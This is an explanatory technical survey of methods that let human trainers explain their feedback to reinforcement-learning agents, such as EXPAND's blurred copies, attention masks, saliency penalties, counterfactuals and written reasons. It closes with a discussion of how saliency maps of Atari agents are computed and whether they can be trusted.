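The formula in Guan and colleagues' 2021 paper swaps the two parts and would blur the marked boxes, the opposite of what the text describes. The error probably comes from an earlier workshop paper, *Explanation Augmented Feedback in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and Kambhampati, 2020), which has the same formula but adds that the inverse mask gives the image with irrelevant regions blurred.

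Guan and colleagues chose blurring because it hides objects without adding new ones. Covering the unmarked regions with black rectangles would hide them more completely, but a black rectangle can look like an object in the game. In Pixel-Taxi, one of their test games, a taxi has to pick up the right passenger and drive to a destination marked by a black square.

However, large features can survive blurring. EXPAND makes five blurred copies of each state, with filters 5 or 11 pixels wide on a screen of 84 by 84 pixels. That is enough to smear the digits of a score, but a mountain range on the horizon would keep roughly the same shape and position, so the network could still base its decisions on it. The 2020 paper describes altering whole objects as better, for example by moving the other passengers in the taxi game or changing the background colour in Pong, but also as potentially very difficult,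 even in simulated games.

### Learning from the judgment

EXPAND has no separate feedback model. It uses each judgment to change the Q-values directly, by comparing the judged action with the action that currently has the highest Q-value:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

This is the advantage for an agent that always takes its highest-valued action. It is zero for that action and negative for all the others. If the trainer says "good", the *advantage loss* is the amount by which the action falls short of the top:

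$$L_A^{\text{good}} = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)$$

If the trainer says "bad", there is a loss only while the action still has the highest value:

$$L_A^{\text{bad}} = \begin{cases} Q(s,a) - \left[\max_{a' \neq a} Q(s,a') - l_m\right] & \text{if } A(s,a) = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } A(s,a) < 0 \end{cases}$$

The loss for a bad action becomes zero as soon as another action has a higher value, however small the gap. It therefore doesn't quite enforce the margin $l_m$ as Guan and colleagues describe it, which is to force the bad action's value at least $l_m$ below that of the best alternative.

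Like Advise but unlike COACH, EXPAND treats a judgment as a label for whether the action is the best one, whatever the agent's current policy. Under this reading, an old label stays valid, so EXPAND can replay it without the correction that Deep COACH needs. But trainers don't always use "good" to mean "best". A trainer might praise an agent for braking behind the slow car because it used to crash. EXPAND would then raise the value of braking above that of every other action, and the label would still be in the buffer when the agent was ready to learn to overtake.

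Unlike DQN-TAMER, EXPAND uses both the trainer's judgments and the reward to update the same Q-values, so a mistaken judgment can distort them. Knox and Stone's experiments suggest that this kind of interference can make learning worse.

### Learning from the boxes

EXPAND uses the blurred copies in two ways. First, it calculates the advantage loss for each copy as well as for the original, because an action that was bad is still bad when the scenery is out of focus. Second, it adds an *invariance loss*, the average difference between the Q-values for the original and those for the copies:

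$$L_I = \frac{1}{gK}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\sum_{a} \left|Q(s,a) - Q(\phi_i(s),a)\right|$$

Here $g$ is the number of copies, $\phi_i(s)$ is the $i$-th copy and $K$ is the number of actions. The total feedback loss is a weighted sum:

$$L_F = 1.0\,L_A + 0.1\,L_I$$

Suppose there is a car in the left lane and the agent steers into it. The trainer says "bad" and marks the agent's own car and the one it hit. To keep the example short, there is only one blurred copy, and the network gives these invented Q-values:

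| | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Blurred copy | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Difference | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

In the original image, "left" has the highest value. With a margin of 0.1, the advantage loss is 2.0 − (1.5 − 0.1) = 0.6. In the copy, "stay" already has the highest value, so the advantage loss is 0. The invariance loss is the average of the three differences, (0.6 + 0 + 0.1)/3 = 0.233. The total is therefore

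$$1.0 \times (0.6 + 0) + 0.1 \times 0.233 = 0.623$$

The table also shows that something outside the boxes was wrongly raising the network's value for steering left, since that value falls by 0.6 when the background is blurred. A plain "bad" would lower the value of steering left in this image, but the network could still be responding to the background. It could learn, for example, that steering left is bad when the horizon looks a certain way. The invariance loss penalizes this solution, because the values would change whenever the software blurs the horizon.

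The invariance loss can't correct the mistake by itself, because it would shrink just as much if the copy's value rose to 2.0 as if the original's fell to 1.4. The trainer's judgment determines which way the values move, through the advantage loss, which lowers the value of "left" and raises the value of "stay" in the original.

The invariance loss has a small weight for a related reason. A network that gave every action the same value in every state would have an invariance loss of zero but be useless for choosing actions, according to the 2020 paper. In the example, the invariance loss contributes only 0.023 of the total of 0.623. The invariance loss's weight of 0.1 in the 2021 paper comes from earlier work on ordinary augmentation. Guan and colleagues did not tune the advantage loss's weight of 1.0.

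In their slides, Guan and colleagues describe the invariance loss as the inverse of a common way to explain an agent, which alters parts of an image to find out which ones affect a trained network's output. EXPAND starts with a person's knowledge of which parts should matter and trains the network so that altering the others has little effect.

### What if the trainer forgets a box?

The invariance loss applies to every action, but the trainer has explained a judgment of only one. Suppose the example also includes a car in the right lane. It had nothing to do with the collision on the left, so the trainer leaves it unmarked. The software blurs it, and the invariance loss then pushes the network to give steering right the same value whether the car is clear or blurred. The trainer therefore has to box everything that matters for any action, which is more than the question "why was this bad?"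 would naturally suggest.

The 2020 version reduced this problem by averaging the differences only over actions the trainer had judged, but the 2021 version averages over the full set of actions. Guan and colleagues' synthetic trainer marked all the vehicles in front of the player, whichever action it was judging, so the simulated trials don't show what happens when boxes are missing.

An unnecessary box does less harm than a missing one. If the trainer marks a tree beside the road, the copies leave it sharp, and the network has to learn from the rewards that the tree doesn't matter, as it would have without any boxes. The Enduro interface starts with all the detected objects selected, so a hurried trainer who deselects too few loses some of the benefit but doesn't train the agent to ignore a car.

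Even a complete set of boxes may not fully justify the invariance loss. Guan and colleagues reason that changes to irrelevant regions should not alter the agent's policy, but their loss is stricter because it penalizes changes in the Q-values. In a driving game with a clock on the screen, for example, the best way around the next car doesn't depend on the clock, so the trainer leaves it unmarked. But the total future reward depends on it, because an agent with a minute left can overtake more cars than one with five seconds left. A network that estimates these values correctly will therefore have a higher invariance loss than one that ignores the clock. The loss's low weight limits this problem. A loss that compared only the differences between the actions' Q-values would avoid it, since the clock raises or lowers all of them together.

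### Masking the image with predicted attention

EXPAND needs the boxes only during training. When the agent plays, its network receives the ordinary screen images. Another approach is to darken the irrelevant parts of each image before the network receives it during play. The trainer can't mark every new image, so a second network has to learn to predict the marks.

This idea comes from imitation learning. In *AGIL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) recorded three people playing eight Atari games while an eye tracker measured where they looked. One network learned to predict the players' gaze as a heat map. Multiplying the screen image by this map gave a masked image in which only the regions players tended to look at remained bright. A second network then learned to predict the players' actions from both the masked and original images.

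Zhang and colleagues use predicted gaze instead of recorded gaze partly because a player can look at only one point at a time but may be attending to two or three objects, and the predicted heat map can highlight all of them. The prediction also smooths out measurement errors and is available when the agent plays without a person. A map learned from 15 minutes of one player's gaze was already fairly accurate.

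Gaze can provide information that the image doesn't. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine among enemies that look alike. If one is to the left and another is above, the image alone doesn't show which one the player is going after. With the gaze masks, the network's accuracy in predicting the players' actions rose from 46 to 62 percent in Seaquest and from 55 to 71 percent in Ms. Pac-Man, but only from 61 to 62 percent in Enduro.

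Guan and colleagues adapted this method to reinforcement learning and called it Ex-AGIL. The trainer's boxes replace the gaze data, and the attention network learns to predict whether each pixel would lie inside a box. The agent then learns from the masked images, the game's reward and the trainer's judgments, without blurred copies.

Ex-AGIL assumes that the attention network's predictions are right for images the trainer has never marked. If the network gives a car a value of 0.1, a car pixel with a brightness of 0.8 drops to 0.08 in the masked image, and the car almost vanishes. AGIL's second input guards against this by providing the whole, unmasked image. But the agent gains less from the trainer's boxes the more it relies on that input.

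The assumption is also harder to meet in reinforcement learning than in imitation. AGIL's attention network finished training before the second network started, and both trained on a fixed set of recordings. In Ex-AGIL, the two networks train at the same time. Early on, the agent learns from images masked by a network that has been trained on few boxes, and the masks keep changing as that network improves. As the agent gets better, it also reaches new parts of the game where nobody has marked anything yet.

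*Uni-RLHF* describes adding the predicted map to the image as an extra channel, like a fourth colour, instead of using it as a mask. This leaves the picture intact, so the agent can learn to ignore a poor prediction. *ViSaRL* (2024) trains a predictor on a small number of maps marked by people, then uses the predicted maps when pretraining the image encoder, so the trainer's knowledge influences which features the encoder learns to extract.

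### Penalizing the wrong reasons

A third approach leaves the images unchanged and compares the network's saliency map with the trainer's boxes. It comes from supervised learning, where a network can give correct answers for reasons that later stop holding.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, demonstrated the problem with images of handwritten digits. They added a small grey square to a corner of every training image, with a shade that depended on the digit (180 for a 3, 80 for a 7). In the test images, the shades were random. The network got 99.6 percent of the training images right but only 55 percent of the test images, because it had learned to rely on the squares. Without the squares, the same kind of network got 96 percent of the test images right.

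To measure how much a network relies on a pixel, Ross and colleagues use the *input gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets brighter. A person marks the pixels that shouldn't matter, and the training adds a penalty for large gradients there. For a single image, with $A_d = 1$ for pixels marked as irrelevant and 0 for all others, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda \sum_d \left(A_d\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log p_k\right)^2$$

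where $p_k$ is the probability that the network assigns to answer $k$ and $y$ is the right answer. (A standard term that keeps the weights small is left out here.) The first part rewards right answers and the second penalizes wrong reasons. In most of the experiments $\lambda$ was 1,000, so a marked pixel with a gradient of 0.02 added 0.4 to the loss. With this penalty on the grey squares, the network did as well on the test images as a network that had never seen the squares.

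Ross and colleagues penalize large gradients in irrelevant places but don't require large ones in relevant places. When a network's confidence in its answer is very high, slightly changing even an important pixel hardly affects the output, so a small gradient there isn't a fault. They also prefer penalizing gradients to deleting the marked pixels, since a person's marks may be imprecise.

Such marks can greatly reduce the number of training examples a network needs. In another experiment, the network could classify tiny coloured images by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Ordinary training needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95 percent accuracy, but with a penalty on everything except the corners, fewer than 100 were enough. When Ross and colleagues penalized the corners instead, accuracy was worse than without marks until the training set was large.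 They suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn. Marks can therefore slow learning if they steer the network away from an easy rule that works.

The gradient is also an imperfect measure of what a network relies on, because it describes the effect of very small changes to a pixel rather than the effect of removing a whole object. *Right for Better Reasons* similarly objects that input gradients only approximate the boundary between one answer and another.

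*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) compared the penalty with *counterexamples*, a related technique that resembles EXPAND. Counterexamples are copies of an image that keep the label but replace the irrelevant part with random values. The experiment used pictures of clothing with misleading patches, and a program supplied perfect corrections. Without corrections, the network classified 48 percent of the test images correctly. One counterexample per image raised this to 82 percent, and three raised it to 85 percent, the same as the gradient penalty. The two techniques can therefore work equally well in classification, although only the one based on altered copies worked well in Guan and colleagues' games.

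Their version of the penalty, Attention-Align, compares the trainer's boxes with a saliency map from an attention module. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues developed the module in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019). It comes after the convolutional layers and gives each location in the image a weight that determines how strongly the features there pass to the rest of the network. Drawing these weights on the screen produces the map. In six Atari games, agents with the module scored about as well as agents without it.

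Attention-Align adds the average squared difference between the map $e$ and the mask $M$ of the trainer's boxes:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} (M_p - e_p)^2$$

Here $p$ runs over the $N$ pixels. If the map's value is 0.9 on the score display, which is outside the boxes, each of those pixels adds 0.81 to the sum. If its value is 0.3 on the car ahead, which is inside a box, each of those pixels adds 0.49. Attention-Align differs most from the method of Ross and colleagues in the second case, because it penalizes the network for responding too little to a marked region, even if one edge of the car is enough to steer correctly.

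This approach assumes that the map shows what drives the agent's decision and that a good agent's map would look like the trainer's boxes. The first assumption can fail because a bright spot on the map means only that features from that location reach the later layers, which may make little use of them.

The second method can fail because the attention map is too coarse. In the standard DQN network, each unit of the last convolutional layer responds to a patch of 36 by 36 pixels, about 18 percent of the screen. The map is made of overlapping patches of this size, so it can't match a 10-by-10-pixel box around a distant car. Part of the penalty would remain however well the agent drove, and training would keep adjusting the attention weights to reduce it. Nikulin and colleagues also built a network with smaller patches and sharper maps, but agents using it earned lower scores.

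## Does the trainer's explanation speed up learning?

When a synthetic trainer supplied the boxes, EXPAND agents needed about a third less training than the methods they were compared with in three of five tasks. The evidence from human trainers is much more limited because it comes from one game and three graduate students.

### EXPAND with a synthetic trainer

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on Pixel-Taxi and four Atari games. In Pixel-Taxi, the agent drives a taxi around a small grid with several passengers, each a dot of a different colour. It earns a reward only when it drops the right passenger at the destination. Passengers start every episode in new positions, so the agent has to recognize the right one rather than memorize a route. The Atari games were Pong, Asterix, Enduro and Montezuma's Revenge. Each Enduro episode lasted 1,000 steps, and in Montezuma's Revenge the agent only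 had to solve the first room.

The rules that drew the boxes differed by task. In Pong, they marked the ball and both paddles. In Asterix and Montezuma's Revenge, they marked the player and any nearby enemies, targets or other important objects.

The most informative comparison is between EXPAND and DQN-Feedback, an agent that learns from the same reward and the same kind of judgments but gets no boxes or blurred copies. The other baseline is DQN-TAMER. All results are averages over five runs.

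In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, EXPAND learned a near-optimal policy with 35 percent fewer steps. In Enduro, it consistently scored above 60 after 80,000 steps, while DQN-TAMER needed 120,000. It also did much better than both baselines in Asterix. In Montezuma's Revenge, EXPAND beat DQN-TAMER but only matched DQN-Feedback, so the boxes made no difference there.

The saving in Enduro may not be due to the boxes alone, because EXPAND and DQN-TAMER also learn from the judgments in different ways. The learning curves show EXPAND well ahead of DQN-Feedback in Enduro too, but Guan and colleagues don't say how many steps it saved in that comparison.

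Montezuma's Revenge is difficult mainly because the agent has to make a long series of correct moves before it earns any reward. A trainer who approves of each correct move already solves most of that problem. This is probably why knowing which objects mattered didn't help much.

The agent asked for feedback on a fixed schedule, so the savings in feedback and the savings in steps are the same result in different units. In Enduro, 80,000 steps correspond to 20 replays, and 120,000 steps to 30.

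The synthetic trainer's boxes were accurate and took no human effort, so the 35 percent is probably closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary trainer would achieve.

### Is it the boxes or the extra copies?

EXPAND's agents might learn faster simply because the blurred copies give them more images to train on, whatever the trainer marked. To check this, Guan and colleagues replaced EXPAND's copies with ordinary ones, either blurring the whole screen or cropping it at random. They also tested the two other methods that use the boxes, Ex-AGIL and Attention-Align:

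| Method | What it does with the boxes | Result compared with DQN-Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| EXPAND | Blurs everything outside them | Better in four tasks, equal in Montezuma's Revenge |
| Ex-AGIL | Learns to predict them and masks the image | Better only in Pong |
| Attention-Align | Compares them with the agent's saliency map | No usable policy in any task |
| Blurring the whole screen | Ignores them | No better, and worse in some tasks |
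| Random cropping | Ignores them | No better, and worse in some tasks |

The last two rows show that extra copies aren't enough and that it matters which part of the image the software alters. They don't show that boxes are better than ordinary augmentation at its best. Other researchers have greatly improved sample efficiency with random cropping, but Guan and colleagues used it only on states the trainer had judged, to match EXPAND. They didn't test an agent that trained on cropped copies of every step, which might have learned as fast as EXPAND without any boxes.

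Ex-AGIL made learning worse in the games with more complicated screens. Guan and colleagues suggest that its attention network fails on states that weren't in its training data. Pong's screen has little more than a ball and two paddles, so the network can probably learn to predict the boxes from a few examples.

Attention-Align's failure is more surprising, because its agents also received the game's reward and the trainer's judgments. The penalty for not matching the boxes must have disrupted what they would otherwise have learned. Guan and colleagues suspect that matching the boxes conflicts with earning reward, and that deep reinforcement learning is too unstable for this kind of penalty. They gave the penalty a weight of 0.1, following earlier work on classification. A smaller weight might have done less damage, since a weight of zero removes the penalty.

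A similar penalty works well for classifying images. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) describes CYBORG, a method that penalizes a network for relying on regions that people didn't consider important. Networks trained this way were more accurate at detecting synthetic faces, attempts to fool iris scanners and abnormalities in chest X-rays, and they needed much less training data. The correct answers in those tasks are fixed, but a DQN agent's targets depend on its own predictions and shift throughout training, which may be why the same kind of penalty caused so much trouble for DQN.

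Guan and colleagues also tested two reduced versions, one without the blurred copies in the advantage loss and one without them in the invariance loss. Both learned much faster than DQN-Feedback, though more slowly than the full version, and eventually reached near-optimal policies. In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, going from one blurred copy to five or twelve improved the results only slightly, so most of the benefit seems to come from showing the network a single contrast between what the trainer marked and the rest of the screen.

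### Thirty minutes with human trainers

The only test of EXPAND with human trainers used Enduro. The trainers were three graduate students, and each method had three runs, each taking at most 30 minutes of the trainer's time.

The EXPAND agents had clearly better learning curves than the DQN-Feedback agents, with 16 percent fewer judgments (2,026 on average, compared with 2,405). Because both methods had the same limit on the trainer's time, this comparison is more relevant to a busy trainer than the simulated ones, where explanations took no time.

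But three runs per method are very few. In the Deep TAMER and museum studies, results varied a lot between trainers, so a single unusually good trainer could account for much of the difference here. Guan and colleagues call EXPAND's lead significant but don't report a statistical test. They also don't say whether the same students used both methods. If they did, the order matters, because someone who has already spent half an hour judging Enduro will probably do it better the second time.

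The counts of judgments are also hard to interpret, because Guan and colleagues don't say whether they counted the trainers' responses or all the images in the 1.8-second window that the software labelled from each response. At 20 images per second, one response would cover 36 images, so fewer than 60 responses could label 2,026 of them. Trainers would then have responded about once every half minute, a much more comfortable pace than once every second. If the totals count images, the argument that explanations take little time is also weaker, since the number of labelled images is almost no guide to how long a trainer spent on each explanation.

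As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the human trial, on Enduro or any other game. Later researchers have mostly tried other ways for trainers to explain their feedback, and many have again relied on synthetic trainers.

### Saying what would have been better

A trainer can also explain negative feedback by describing what would have earned positive feedback. Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, added two types of such explanations to TAMER. With a *counterfactual action*, the trainer names a different action that would have been good in the same state ("you should have braked"). With a *counterfactual state*, the trainer describes a state in which the same action would have been good ("steering left would be fine if that lane were empty").

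The agent treats the explanation as a second judgment. In the earlier TAMER example, a single "bad" left the predictions at 0.08 for steering left and 0.05 for braking, so the agent would steer left again. But if the trainer adds that braking would have been good, the prediction for braking rises towards +1, to 0.145. The agent brakes the next time, after one response instead of two.

A third term in the loss uses the contrast between the two judgments:

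$$L = L_{\text{judgment}} + L_{\text{counterfactual}} + \max\left(0, \cos(E, E_{cf})\right)$$

$E$ and $E_{cf}$ are vectors (lists of numbers) that the network uses to represent what the agent did and the better alternative. Their cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so the term pushes the network to represent the bad case and the good case differently.

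Karalus and Lindner expected the explanations to help most at the start of training, and they base this on a standard result about the gap between an expert's policy $\pi^*$ and the agent's policy $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi} = \sum_s \pi^*(s) \sum_a \left[\pi^*(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\right] Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $\pi^*(s)$ is how often the expert visits state $s$. Suppose there is only one state, where braking is worth 8 and steering left is worth 2, and the expert always brakes. If the agent brakes half the time, the gap is 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 3. If it brakes nine times out of ten, the gap is 0.6. An untrained agent rarely does what an expert would, so the trainer mostly judges its behaviour "bad". A counterfactual shows the agent some of the expert's behaviour that it might not find by itself for a long time.

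The experiments used a synthetic trainer and three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and reaching a goal at a random position in a grid world (MiniGrid). Each method had 25 runs per task. Karalus and Lindner measured the *optimality gap* over the whole of training. It is 0 for an agent that plays perfectly throughout and 1 for one that acts at random. Agents with counterfactual actions learned faster than plain TAMER agents, especially early on, and the lead shrank as both approached the maximum score. Counterfactual states helped less and gave poor results in some tasks. Karalus and Lindner think this is because an agent can use a better action as soon as it returns to the same state, but may not know how to reach a better state.

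They also made the trainer less reliable. Counterfactuals still helped when it gave feedback less often. When they mixed in random responses to lower the quality of its feedback to 75 percent, counterfactual actions still did better than plain TAMER, but counterfactual states struggled to match plain TAMER. When there are only a few actions to choose from, a random one has a fair chance of being reasonable, but a random state probably has nothing to do with the trainer's reason.

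In another test, the trainer added a correct judgment of a random state and action instead of a counterfactual. This helped less, which suggests that counterfactuals do more than add data. However, Karalus and Lindner switched off the contrast term for the random judgments, which could account for part of the difference.

The gain on CartPole may also depend on using TAMER. The agent can only push the cart left or right, so when the trainer calls one push bad, this implies that the other would have been good. TAMER doesn't infer this, because it predicts the judgment of each action separately. Advise would infer it from the "bad" alone.

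A counterfactual action is close to action advice given after the fact, so unlike a box, it requires a trainer who knows the right action. Karalus and Lindner didn't test any human trainers or measure how much mental effort counterfactuals take. They suggest that a person could describe a counterfactual state by dragging objects on the screen. This is practical in a small grid world but probably much slower than pressing a key.

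### Following the trainer's eyes

Trainers already look at what matters to them, so a camera could record their gaze as an explanation without extra work. The strongest results for gaze come from imitation learning. Zhang and colleagues report that agents perform much better when they learn from players' gaze as well as their actions, including in Atari games. The benefit varies by game. In AGIL, it was large in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man but almost zero in Enduro, where Guan and colleagues' human trainers had success with boxes.

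These results may not carry over to evaluative feedback. A player looks at what matters for the next action, while a trainer watches the agent play and may be looking at the score or waiting for a crash. Zhang and colleagues suggest, as an idea for later research, that gaze could help explain why a trainer gave a particular judgment.

The drawback of gaze is that researchers usually need an eye tracker to record it, and *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) points out that the experiment also needs careful design to avoid noise and distractions. Zhang and colleagues note that newer software can estimate gaze in real time with an ordinary webcam, tablet or phone. This would make gaze much cheaper to collect if the estimates are precise enough to separate objects that are close together on the screen.

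*AutoFocus-IL* uses a vision-language model, instead of gaze or boxes, to pick out the important objects in recordings of a task, then turns them into saliency maps for imitation learning. The paper reports that this provides many of the benefits of human marks, including better data efficiency, without extra work for people. A model of this kind could probably mark the car ahead in Enduro, since anyone who knows about driving would do the same. But it couldn't infer that a particular museum visitor wanted Mario to pick up the mushroom unless the visitor said so.

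### Adding reasons to a preference

Since 2024, several researchers have added explanations to comparisons between two clips. A preference, like a rating of "good" or "bad", doesn't include the trainer's reason. If one clip shows a slow robot keeping away from people and the other shows a fast robot passing close to them, the trainer's choice doesn't show whether it was based on speed or distance.

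Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, lets the trainer mark the time steps that were most important for the choice. A feedback model learns from the preferences, and the software works out how much each step affects the model's predictions. It does this by adding a little random noise to the state and action, measuring how quickly the predicted reward changes with each number in them, and averaging over several noisy copies:

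$$\hat{e}_t = \sum_j \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial\, \hat{r}(x_t + \epsilon_i)}{\partial x_{t,j}}\right|$$

Here $x_t$ is the state and action at step $t$, $j$ runs over the numbers they contain, and $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in the $i$-th copy. Training penalizes the model when these values disagree with the trainer's marks. Another penalty keeps most values small, because people usually mark only a few steps. Marking steps is easier than marking individual numbers in the state, which may come from sensors the trainer doesn't understand.

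This method is close to Attention-Align, but it penalizes the feedback model instead of the agent. The feedback model learns from fixed labels, as a classifier does, and the agent then learns from that model's rewards. In tests on three simulated walking robots, with a synthetic trainer and 700 comparisons per run, Karalus found that the marks can speed up learning. Penalizing a feedback model for relying on the wrong reasons may therefore be safer than penalizing the agent itself.

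*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) tested written reasons with human trainers. After choosing a clip, the trainer can type a sentence explaining the choice. GPT-4 then matches the sentence to features on a list the researchers prepared, such as speed and distance to people, and labels each one as praised or criticized. If a trainer writes that the robot stayed further away from people, the software finds the part of the preferred clip where the distance was greatest. The feedback model learns to give this part, called a *highlight*, a higher reward after praise and a lower one after criticism.

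This can go wrong when the reason compares the two clips. A trainer who writes that the robot moved more slowly means that its overall speed was better than in the other clip, but the software looks for the slowest part of the preferred clip, which might be a moment when the robot was standing still.

In simulation, PREDILECT agents learned faster with 200 queries than agents trained on preferences alone with 400. The synthetic trainer made mistakes in 10 percent of its feedback. On Cheetah, a simulated running robot, PREDILECT reached a final reward of 2,378. Agents trained on highlights without preferences reached 635 with 200 queries and 968 with 400, so the two kinds of feedback worked much better together.

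However, the simulated explanations were unusually helpful because they came close to revealing the reward itself. On Cheetah, the synthetic trainer highlighted moments according to the robot's forward speed, which makes up nearly all of the task's reward. On the other task, Reacher, it used the distance between the robot's finger and the goal, which is the main part of the reward.

For the human study, Holk and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and had 20 usable participants in each of two groups. Each participant watched pairs of videos of a simulated robot moving among three people towards a goal, and answered 20 queries. One group gave only preferences, while the other could also write reasons and did so in 61 percent of the cases where they had a preference. The agent trained with the written reasons reached a reward of just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for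 the agent trained on preferences alone.

Each group answered 400 queries in total, so the human study is evidence that explanations improve the result from the same number of queries, not that they halve the number needed. The evidence is also statistically weaker than 20 people per group would suggest, because each group's answers all went into one reward model and so aren't 20 separate tests of the method. Holk and colleagues report that sessions lasted about 25 minutes but don't give separate times for the two groups, so we can't tell how much time the typing added.

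Judging by a human reader's labels, GPT-4 identified the right features in about 86 percent of cases and correctly told praise from criticism in 77 percent. When GPT-4 misses a feature, the agent learns from the preference as usual. Reporting a feature that isn't in the text is worse, and the human reader didn't find about 12 percent of the features GPT-4 reported.

A simpler way to collect reasons is to let trainers tick them on a list. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, had people compare clips of a simulated off-road robot driving to a goal and tick reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They collected 350 comparisons. One network learned to predict both the preferences and the reasons, so the reasons influenced which features it used to assign rewards. The agent then learned from both the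 task's own reward and a weighted version of these rewards.

The experiment also included regularization, a common technique that requires nothing from the trainer. Here it keeps the predicted rewards small and stops them from changing abruptly between steps. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot reached the goal without a collision, and how often three raters preferred its driving without knowing which method had produced it:

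| Reward model learned from | Success (weight 0.1) | Success (weight 0.2) | Raters' preference (weight 0.1) | Raters' preference (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Preferences with regularization | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Preferences and reasons with regularization | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

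The reasons doubled the raters' preference at the lower weight and nearly tripled it at the higher one, but regularization alone (third row) did at least as well on every measure in the table. Adding the reasons to regularization raised the success rate at one weight and lowered it at the other, and the raters hardly noticed a difference. The reasons did help the robot stay further from obstacles at both weights, which matters if safety is the goal.

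Karalus observes that researchers have reported faster learning with most methods that add human annotations. Given Nayak and colleagues' results, it matters what each method was compared with. An explanation may improve a poorly regularized model mainly by limiting what it can learn, and a technique that takes none of the trainer's time can sometimes do the same. Guan and colleagues partly addressed this for EXPAND by testing ordinary blurring and cropping, but Holk and colleagues compared PREDILECT only with learning from preferences alone.

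## Can an agent's saliency map be trusted, and do people understand the agent better with it?

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained an Enduro agent that never drove as well as a person. Its saliency map was bright on the distant mountains and dark on the blue car the agent should have been avoiding. They presume that the agent was using the mountains to navigate. A trainer who saw this map would have a plausible explanation for the bad driving. But the explanation is useful only if the map reflects what the network responds to and the trainer reads it correctly.

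### How to compute a saliency map

The simplest method plots the input gradient at each pixel, which Ross and colleagues used to measure how much a network relies on that pixel. The whole map takes only one backward pass through the network, but it tends to be speckled and hard to read. Greydanus and colleagues suggest this is because a gradient may point towards a change that would never occur in the game, such as a slight brightening of scattered pixels. *Guided backpropagation* produces a cleaner map by discarding negative gradients during the backward pass.

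*Grad-CAM* works with features instead of pixels. A convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, each recording how strongly one pattern is present at each location. As Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro describe it in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), the method first averages the gradients over all $Z$ locations to get a weight for each feature map $A^k$:

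$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $y$ is the network's output for one action. The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

Suppose $y$ is the output for braking. One feature map responds to cars and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to the horizon and has a weight of −0.2. Where the car map is 2 and the horizon map is 0, the heat map shows 1.0. Where the car map is 0 and the horizon map is 3, the weighted sum is −0.6 and the heat map shows nothing, although the horizon is lowering the output for braking. The software then enlarges the heat map to the size of the screen, which can make it imprecise about small objects.

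Perturbation methods change part of the image and measure how far the output moves. Greydanus and colleagues blur one small patch at a time. If $I_t$ is the current image, $A(I_t)$ a blurred copy of it, and $M(i,j)$ a soft-edged mask that is strongest at position $(i,j)$, the altered image is

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \left(1-M(i,j)\right) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

EXPAND mixes sharp and blurred images in much the same way to train an agent, but here the network stays as it is. The saliency of the patch is

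$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2$$

where $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of images so far and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the patch blurred in the latest image. The symbol $\pi_u$ stands for the *logits*, the numbers that the softmax function turns into the probabilities of the actions.

Suppose the agent is behind the slow car, with two possible actions and these invented logits:

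| | Steer left | Brake | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 2.0 | 1.0 | |
| Car ahead blurred | 0.8 | 1.4 | ½(1.2² + 0.4²) = 0.80 |
| Score display blurred | 1.9 | 1.2 | ½(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.025 |

The car is 32 times as salient as the score display, so the map would be bright on the car and almost dark on the score. Greydanus and colleagues compute saliency at every fifth pixel in each direction. Their images are 80 by 80 pixels, so this makes 256 patches, each of which requires another pass through the network. They make a second map the same way from the network's estimate of the state's value.

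Squaring the differences removes their sign, so the map can't show that the car was a reason for steering left and against braking. A bright patch may also have no effect on behaviour. If blurring a clock raised both logits by 1, its saliency would be ½(1² + 1²) = 1.0, more than the car's, but the softmax would give the same probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues used logits instead of probabilities because the maps were sharper.

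A dark patch on a saliency map can mislead, because the agent may still be using information about what is there. In Pong, an agent trained by Greydanus and colleagues beat the built-in opponent over 95 percent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map was bright on its own paddle and dark on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned a fixed routine for a fully predictable game and hardly needed to follow the ball. But the agent also has a memory of earlier images. If it can work out the ball's position from those, blurring the ball in a single image removes little information.

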